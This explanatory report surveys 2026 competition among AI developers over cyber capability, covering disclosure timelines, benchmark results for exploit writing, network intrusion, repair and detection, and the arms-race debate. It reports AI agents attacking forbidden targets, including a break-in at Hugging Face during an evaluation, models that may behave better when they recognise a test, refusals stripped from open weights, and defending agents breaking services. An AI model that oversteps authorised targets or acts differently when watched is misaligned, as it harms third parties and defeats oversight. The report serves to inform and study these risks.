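# Competition among AI developers in offensive and defensive cybersecurity capability

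## Software flaws, the AI models that find them, and the companies that build those models

Several companies now compete to build AI models that are good at computer security. These are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and computer code and can then write both. A strong model can find flaws in software, write attacks that exploit them, and write repairs, so the same model can help both attackers and defenders.

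The competition drew wide attention in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (Williams, 2026) describes the two companies' opposite approaches to release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of security practitioners, who had to pass verification checks. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on some attack tests.

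Does competition among these companies change who gets such models, and when? Do defenders gain more from the models than attackers do? Both answers depend on what happens to a flaw between the day a programmer writes it and the day the last user installs the fix.

### The life of a flaw

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The formal definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, specifies the harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an outsider reads data, alters it or stops the system from working. An *exploit* is the working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw.

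Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a free operating system with a reputation for security. In 1998, OpenBSD's programmers added a feature that speeds up the resending of lost network data, but left a small gap in its checks. Ordinary traffic never triggers the flaw, but an attacker who sent the right data could have crashed any OpenBSD machine that responds over the network. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems.

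For all those years the flaw was a *zero-day*, a flaw that has no fix yet, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare. Attackers have the most freedom with these flaws because even a careful owner has no update to install. Some coding mistakes are harmless at first and become exploitable later. FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, contained a mistake from 2003 that became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganized the code around it.

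Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily build a working exploit for the FFmpeg flaw, and many other flaws are also hard to exploit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, therefore separates discovery from exploit development. An attacker needs both, but a defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit. A working exploit does prove that the flaw is real, so nobody has to check whether the report is a false alarm.

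A well-meaning finder who discovers a flaw before an attacker does usually reports it privately to the vendor that sells the software or, for open-source software, to a *maintainer*, a person, often a volunteer, who accepts and publishes changes to the project. AI developers now send such reports in large numbers. Anthropic (2026) states on its public dashboard that, for some findings, one of six outside security firms first reproduces the problem, rates it and writes it up for the maintainer. More than half of the reports go straight to the maintainer without that independent check. Until the flaw is fixed, an attacker may find it independently.

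The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program usually gives a flaw a unique number, so that people in different organizations know they mean the same one. CVE-2026-5194, for example, is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it would have let an attacker forge the certificates that verify a website's identity, and so put up a fake bank site that looked genuine. Some repaired flaws have no number, because maintainers sometimes ship a fix without publishing a notice.

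A flaw also gets a severity rating. The common scale, CVSS, runs from 0 ("none") to 10 ("critical"), according to the alert service SecAlerts. The wolfSSL flaw counts as critical. These ratings are judgments, so a count of "critical" flaws means little unless readers know whether a model or a person rated them. Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's own rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, Anthropic reported on a larger sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and said that reviewers confirmed that rating for only 62.4% of them.

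The maintainer then writes and releases a repair, or *patch*, as OpenBSD's developers have done. Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, points out that a flaw is fixed for users only when they download and install the update. The time between release and installation is the *patch gap*. Willis also describes an earlier delay, the *upstream patch gap*, which occurs when, for example, a chip maker has repaired its driver but the companies that build devices around the chip have not yet passed the repair on.

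During these gaps the flaw is an *n-day*, meaning it has been fixed or disclosed but is still present on machines without the update. Attackers like n-days because they can compare the old code with the patched code to see where the mistake was. This used to take skill and time, but Silvanovich (2026) writes for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have shortened the work so much that defenders may as well assume it takes attackers no time.

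### The 90-day deadline and why it is shrinking

Publishing a software flaw immediately exposes it to attackers, but waiting indefinitely lets the vendor put off fixing it, so people who find flaws have usually compromised on a 90-day wait. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 was published on day 77. Without a patch, Project Zero published on day 90, or after a short grace period if the vendor was nearly done. The deadline was seven days for flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

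The compromise rests on two assumptions: that nobody else will find the same flaw within three months, and that attackers need time to work backwards from a patch. Two of the companies that build the models have now abandoned the first assumption. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports from January 1, 2027. The company's reason is that other models will increasingly find the same bugs that one model can find. It says it is seeing more of this rediscovery but gives no rate. Google's Project Zero will cut its period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

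Anthropic and Project Zero differ on whether to withhold technical details after a patch. Anthropic still plans to withhold full details for 30 days so that users can update. Project Zero has dropped its separate rollout period because Silvanovich thinks that secrecy after a patch now gives users a false sense of safety.

A shorter deadline can match the speed of attackers, but in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will burn out and give up. In the same article, the security company VulnCheck counts 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Google's team consulted vendors before announcing its policy, and they warned that vendors who could not meet a deadline might stop trying. Partly for that reason, the team chose to shorten the period in steps.

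### Why a model that can program can also attack

A developer that wants to sell a programming assistant cannot easily leave out security skills, because finding a security flaw takes the same steps as tracking down an ordinary bug. Both involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing how it might go wrong, running the program to test the guess, and trying again. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview little more than a program's source code, an isolated place to run it and a short request to look for a vulnerability. They say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this work, and that the skill came with general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

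Z.ai gives a similar account. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* quotes the company's description of GLM-5.3 as "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities". This warrants some caution, because any company would rather present a dangerous skill as a by-product than as a goal. Still, the two companies are rivals with opposite release policies, and neither gains anything by supporting the other's account.

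These skills need not develop at the same time, though. Only a month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. So for a short period, a developer could offer the defensive skill with little of the offensive one. Developers can still decide how much special security training to add, and which customers may use the resulting model for which purposes.

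### The developers and what they offer

Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its product for security teams, Claude Security, scans a company's code and proposes repairs. Anthropic first released the Mythos models, which are better at exploiting software flaws, to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. The company says in *Defense at the pace threats now demand* that it is working toward general access. Anthropic also scans important open-source projects at no cost to their maintainers.

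OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes the company's cybersecurity offerings under that name. They include Codex Security, a tool for investigating and repairing flaws; the GPT Cyber models; and Daybreak Access, which gives verified defenders more permissive tools under closer oversight. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run Patch the Planet, which finds and repairs flaws in open-source projects. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, community banks, infrastructure operators and others.

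Google competes more on cost. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a specialized model for finding, confirming and patching flaws quickly and efficiently. Its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, works with CodeMender, a system that carries a repair from discovery to a tested patch. NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that governments, infrastructure operators and other partners get the model and CodeMender together first, through a program called Fairwind. It also reports a claim by the chief executive of Google, which sells the model, that it produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome bugs as larger models. CodeMender was still in preview in November, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

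Microsoft is both a customer and a competitor. It takes part in Project Glasswing, and it built the only one of the roughly fifteen tests collected by Epoch AI that deals explicitly with defense. In that test, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them. Meta is relevant mainly as a maker of general models. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Muse Spark completed none of the tasks on a test of full attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7%.

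*Red Lines* (2026), an American national-security study, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems. Two of their models appear repeatedly in tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It later ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. Both Chinese models are open-weight, as is GLM-5.3.

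### Safeguards and open weights

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with attacks. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that flag suspicious exchanges), monitor use and check who holds an account. Attackers and defenders ask for the same things, which makes harmful requests difficult to separate from legitimate ones. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, describes how the company sorts requests. It classes looking for vulnerabilities as "dual use", because people often do it for good reasons. It classes writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", and Anthropic planned to block most of it in models for the general public. The company blocked nothing on these grounds for the trusted partners. A *cyber-permissive* model is a version that refuses less security work, for users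 whose identity the developer has checked.

All this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can alter the model and run it privately, with no monitoring and no account to close. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Z.ai could not recall the weights once it had released them. It had taken one precaution, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, by holding them back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model.

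In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model's release significantly increased what malicious actors can do. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product and keeps its weights private. They concede that defenders benefit too, and a hospital or small company that is not on any developer's list of partners can use an open-weight model without asking anyone.

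### Three contests under one name

People who speak of an "AI cyber arms race" may mean any of three contests.

Attackers and defenders compete over particular machines. Attackers try to exploit a flaw before defenders install the patch, and both may be using the same AI model.

AI developers compete for customers and standing. Anthropic has published tests of Z.ai's model, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open weights, and Google advertises its patches by comparing them with those of larger models. The developers are competing partly to sell the best repair tool, which defenders have good reason to welcome.

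*Red Lines* treats Chinese AI systems as a threat to the United States, and Kumari describes how GLM-5.3 revived the argument over China and open models. But countries share much of the software at stake. A wolfSSL fix protects any device on which it is installed, whether Chinese or American.

GLM-5.3 figures in the contests between developers, between countries, and between attackers and defenders, with a different result in each. Z.ai drew closer to its American rivals, and a commentator in Washington may count that as a gain for China. A few vetted security partners had the model for two weeks before Z.ai released the weights. After that, attackers and defenders everywhere could download it, so a developer's or country's lead does not determine whether attackers or defenders are better off.

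## How well AI models attack and defend in tests

Whether a better AI model helps attackers or defenders depends partly on which skills have improved. Security work requires at least five: finding flaws, writing exploits, carrying an intrusion through a network, repairing flaws, and detecting intruders. Both sides look for flaws. Attackers need working exploits, but defenders often don't. Defenders do most of the repair and detection, although attackers who want to stay hidden need to know what defenders can detect.

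Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most security benchmarks measure attack, and many published scores come from developers testing their own models. A developer may want a high score to advertise a model or to justify restricting it, so it matters who ran each test. It also matters how closely the test resembled a real attack.

### Writing exploits

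Anthropic's best-known result comes from a test on SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs the programs in web pages. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in an old version of Firefox, with five tries at each group, or 250 trials in all. To succeed, the model had to turn a crash into an exploit that copied a secret, which requires *code execution* (running instructions of the attacker's choice). Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 trials (72%) and gained partial control in another 29, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced two exploits in an earlier version of the experiment.

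The improvement is large, but the test covers only part of an attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives three caveats about the figure. Every trial starts from a crash that someone has already found. The test leaves out several protections, including the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the experiment.

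Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever crash Mythos Preview started from, so they do not represent 181 separate ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. Mythos Preview is evidently very good at recognizing which crashes are worth pursuing, a skill that would also help a defender with a long list of crashes.

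ExploitBench leaves more protections switched on. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets the flawed program and the patch, much as an attacker does with an n-day. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark breaks an exploit into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically. Each model had three trials per flaw in each of two variants, one of which added prompts about its remaining budget.

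Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the public scoreboard achieved it, on two flaws, and it needed proprietary software around the model. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and the benchmark's creators checked the results. Even a perfect result here would give an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, and reaching the rest of the computer would take a further exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview once wrote a browser exploit that also got through the outer protections, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

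By September 2026, a competitor had passed this score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest general model, scored 100% on ExploitBench. The flaws in that test were old and public, so Astra's training data might have included the answers, a problem known as *contamination*. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the newer flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous general model, scored 11.5%.

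Part of the drop from 100% to 39% may be because the flaws in the newer test are harder, rather than because Astra is less familiar with them. Either way, the newer test better indicates what Astra could do with a flaw that became public last week. Astra still scored more than three times as high as its predecessor on it. These scores come from a version with fewer restrictions, which OpenAI offers to approved defenders.

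ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions collected its 898 repaired flaws from V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and many other programs. The standard version gives the model two hours per flaw, with several protections turned off. Anthropic again ran its own models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if they include cases in which the model got in through a different flaw.

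OpenAI has since reported higher percentages for its models. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, scored 48.5%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The Insider's Russian news article *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives Astra's score as 42.4%. Astra, a general model, therefore did better than the previous generation's security model, which fits the developers' claim that attack skills come with general progress in coding.

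ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they think only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution, even with the protections off. If that estimate holds for OpenAI's runs, GPT-6 Cyber reached roughly 70–80% of the maximum possible score. The scores also do not form a single series. CyberMaterial reported 39.5% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is higher than the score later given for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Either the newer model is worse at this task or OpenAI changed how it ran the test. Because test setups may differ, Mythos Preview's 157 successes, about 17%, cannot be reliably compared with OpenAI's figures.

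Safeguards can also lower a model's score by making it refuse tasks it is able to do. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in RemoteExploitBench, while the version of Astra for approved defenders refused every one. OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel offers a cleaner comparison because GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol used the same testing system. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol for 166.

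In another test, SCONE-bench, the models had to find flaws as well as exploit them in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues chose 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight tries at each contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Anthropic calculates that the simulated takings of its models have doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. That rate is a poor measure of general skill, because the total depends on how much money a few contracts held.

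This progress helps attackers more directly than defenders. A known flaw is of little use to attackers who can't exploit it, and until recently writing an exploit took rare expertise. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Defenders mainly gain a way to check whether reported flaws are real, which Epoch AI thinks partly explains why Mythos Preview raises few false alarms.

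### Finding flaws, and whether Mythos Preview was a jump

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws, but the public evidence supports the claim about exploiting them more strongly. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same season, was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploit writing, so a high score does not establish that a model is unusually good at finding flaws.

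Early skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI notes that some of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. On others, both models scored close to the maximum. For example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark on every one of ten tries, so the test could not have measured how much better it was than a model that solved nearly all of them.

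Epoch AI knows of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still separates the best models. CyberGym comes fairly close. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model reads a description of an old flaw and has to trigger it, so the tasks leave out much of the work of finding the flaw. When Anthropic gave each model one try per task, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

Real-world results are also hard to interpret. Large organizations disclosed far more serious flaws after April, but Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

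One of Anthropic's internal tests partly controls for this. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, then graded the worst crash it caused from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and only one above them. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, roughly twice as many, and took complete control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 did not do in this test. The two models' runs may still have differed in cost, and this is again the developer's own test.

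Results from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, give some support to the skeptics. Its programmers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Because those tools had the first chance to find curl's flaws, this was a hard test of whether Mythos Preview could add anything, and it is a poor measure of how many flaws the model would have found on its own.

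The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, both defenders and attackers could run many cheap models in parallel. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it, because someone has already chosen which code to examine. To match Mythos Preview, a small model would have to search whole projects without raising too many false alarms.

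In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and he blames the press for repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also objects that the company asks for trust while withholding the details of its data. One of his readers replied that without those details Schneier can't establish his denial either. The reader has a point, because the missing data weaken Anthropic's claim without supporting the opposite one.

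Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large step forward in writing exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws, where earlier models were already strong. It thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. The claim about better judgment looks doubtful. Help Net Security reports that the security company Echo examined 27 of the model's findings that had received CVE numbers and found that the model had overstated the severity of 13. Outside reviewers upheld only one of its eight "critical" ratings. The model often missed conditions that made an attack harder in practice, such as the need for a privileged password or key.

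The curl result may not hold for other software. GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, found 81 serious flaws in Firefox after Mozilla had already used several generations of AI models to harden the browser. On a new OpenAI test of websites and web applications, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws and Astra found 32%. Missing flaws is a bigger problem for a defender, who would like to find all of them, than for an attacker, who may need only one.

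Special security training doesn't always make a model better at security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test in which a model searches a project, demonstrates what it finds and writes a report. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI thinks this is because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Missing detail matters more to defenders than to an attacker working alone, because a maintainer has to act on the report.

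### Carrying an intrusion through a network

A single exploit is rarely enough for an attacker to reach the goal. Most attacks on organizations involve a chain of steps, such as surveying the target, stealing passwords and moving between computers, and any step can fail. Researchers use *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks, to test how well AI models carry out these steps.

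The best-known range is "The Last Ones", which belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute. It imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

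Other models soon caught up on this range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, and that the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 completed the 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 of 10. With ten attempts per model, the difference between two and three successes is not meaningful, but the difference between two and seven probably is.

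The institute's range had no defenders at work and lacked tools that real companies often use. The model began with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Epoch AI cites a later result from the institute in which the version released to partners completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed in all ten.

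Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber that comes closer to real conditions. It uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, based on work with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, and 22 shorter tasks in three fields.

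| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

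Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, but its estimates were not very accurate, as both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, and Irregular says that Astra was not able to successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all the recommended protections in place. One of Astra's most striking successes was an attack on a common browser with its sandbox turned off.

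OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion about the same model. In tests led by its experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI now places Astra in "Critical", the highest risk category of its safety policy. The two findings are compatible if the experts gave Astra help that it lacked in Irregular's tests, or if the two companies mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's result does not guarantee that a well-protected system is safe. But both companies' results, like the Firefox test, suggest that extra layers of protection still make attacks considerably harder.

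Defenders also run intrusions, because companies pay *penetration testers* to attack them and report what they find. These testers need a model that attacks only the systems it has permission to attack, a restraint that is of no value to criminals. OpenAI began measuring this after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put a tempting but forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the forbidden target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In the version of the test reported for the Cyber models, GPT-5.6 Cyber stayed within bounds 94.49% of the time and GPT-6 Cyber 99.93%. However, The Insider notes OpenAI's concern that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

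### Writing repairs

Repairing a flaw is hard to compare with attacking it because a repair must also keep the program working. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to measure both under the same conditions, using an attack/defense contest in which two teams each defend a computer while attacking the other's identical one. Each team had one AI agent for attack and one for defense, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, for 46 team results.

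At first sight, the defending agents did much better than the attacking agents. They patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers broke in only 28.3% of the time. If the two skills were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

But patching one flaw doesn't guarantee that a computer is safe or still does its job. When the researchers counted only the teams that patched a flaw and kept all their services running throughout, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%. When they also required that no attacker get in, it fell to 15.2%. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

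In this contest, the main difficulty in defense was making a change without breaking anything else. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins, and knocked out working services. Human operators sometimes had to redirect them. The defenders had less trouble finding flaws, detecting one in 60.9% of cases.

The data are too thin to show parity between attackers and defenders, although Balassone and colleagues describe the result as near-parity and as a challenge to the view that AI favors attackers. For the comparison that requires services to stay up, the 95% range runs from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The matches also took place on only 20 machines, so the 46 results are not fully independent. Two of the seven researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes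 the software that ran the agents, and the paper's summary ends with a call for defenders to adopt tools of that kind.

The rules of the contest helped each side in different ways. The defending agents had full administrator access to their own machine, while the attackers started with only an address. That is realistic enough, but the 15-minute limit is not, because an attacker can return to a real organization the next day. The limit probably hurt attackers more, since they had several steps to complete. The defenders' repairs took effect at once, whereas real repairs may wait weeks for someone to approve and install them. Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and both attack and defense have improved since then.

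Developers' claims about repairs, such as Google's about its Chrome patches, are harder to assess. OpenAI says it sent maintainers proposed patches along with 304 critical Linux findings, but a proposed patch still has to pass the maintainer's review. The US defense research agency DARPA has tested automated repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, and Balassone and colleagues say the challenge showed that it works. They also point out that few tests yet require the defender to keep a service running while somebody attacks it.

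### Detecting intruders

Detection is the least tested of the five skills, though it may matter most when a flaw has no fix, because a defender can still notice someone exploiting the flaw. Epoch AI's collection contains only one direct test of detection, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, in which a model turns reports about attackers into detection rules. The score, from 0 to 1, depends on how well those rules work on activity records from computers and cloud services. The test doesn't cover deciding which alarms to take seriously or getting the intruder out.

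Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, success in the long attack scenarios more than doubled, while success in avoiding detection in Irregular's tests rose only from 51% to 52%. If the same holds outside the tests, newer models get further into a network but are no better at avoiding detection, so a company that monitors its network closely still has a good chance of catching them. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single set of short tasks, so it only weakly supports that conclusion. Models may also get better at hiding once developers or attackers focus on it.

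Models can set off any number of alarms on current ranges and carry on, so good monitoring could change the results a lot. The AI Security Institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. On those ranges, a model that can complete all 32 steps but triggers an alarm at the fourth could lose its access before it gets any further.

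## What would make the competition an arms race

Scores on attack tests rose quickly in 2026, and developers often publish theirs beside their rivals'. People often call this an arms race, but scholars of international relations use the term more narrowly, for a build-up that happens because of a rival. An agreement among developers about attack skills could slow the build-up if they improve their models' skills mainly because their rivals do, but it would change much less if they do so because customers want better programming tools.

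### Arms races and security dilemmas between states

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in *Arms Races* (1958), defined an arms race as a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, caused by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The increase can be in the number or quality of weapons. He counted thirteen such races since 1840, including the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. He left out the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it was apparently unrelated to what any other power was doing. He also excluded arms that governments buy to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

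In 1971, Colin Gray described the participants in an arms race as parties that see each other as adversaries, rapidly increase or improve their arms, and plan their forces taking into account what the other side has done and may do next. His article, excerpted in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, gives the example of the Ulster and Irish Volunteers, who armed at the same time between 1910 and 1914. The participants need not be states, so companies could qualify in principle. Gray also warned that it is extremely hard to tell whether a state armed because of its rival or for domestic reasons.

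Mutual fear can drive a build-up even when nobody wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis defined the *security dilemma* as the fact that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies. If the other country armed in response, both could end up poorer and no safer. Jervis contrasts this with a householder who puts bars on the windows, which need not alarm anyone except criminals.

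### Scharre's case against the term

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He compares AI to electricity, a technology with uses in every industry, rather than to a weapon like a missile or a tank. He also says that governments spend too little on military AI for the term to fit. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. One estimate put US military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defense budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever organization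 can put AI to use.

Wallace's definition of an arms race concerns how fast spending grows, but Scharre gives AI's share of one year's budget. A small share shows that AI isn't driving a surge in the whole budget, but spending on AI could still be growing very fast.

The spending argument is also weaker for cybersecurity than for most military uses. A navy has to pay for its battleships, and its rivals can count them. But when a company trains a model to write code, the model also acquires attack skills that appear in no weapons budget. Scharre notes that private companies make most of the investment in AI, but says that most of it does not go into weapons. That explains why companies spend the money, but not how much attack capability the spending produces.

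Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition between states better than "arms race". His main worry is still that militaries will skip tests to field AI before their competitors. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under time pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre adds that talk of an arms race can itself encourage governments to cut corners. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a related effect in American politics, quoting Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that the United States should beat China by innovating faster and not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations".

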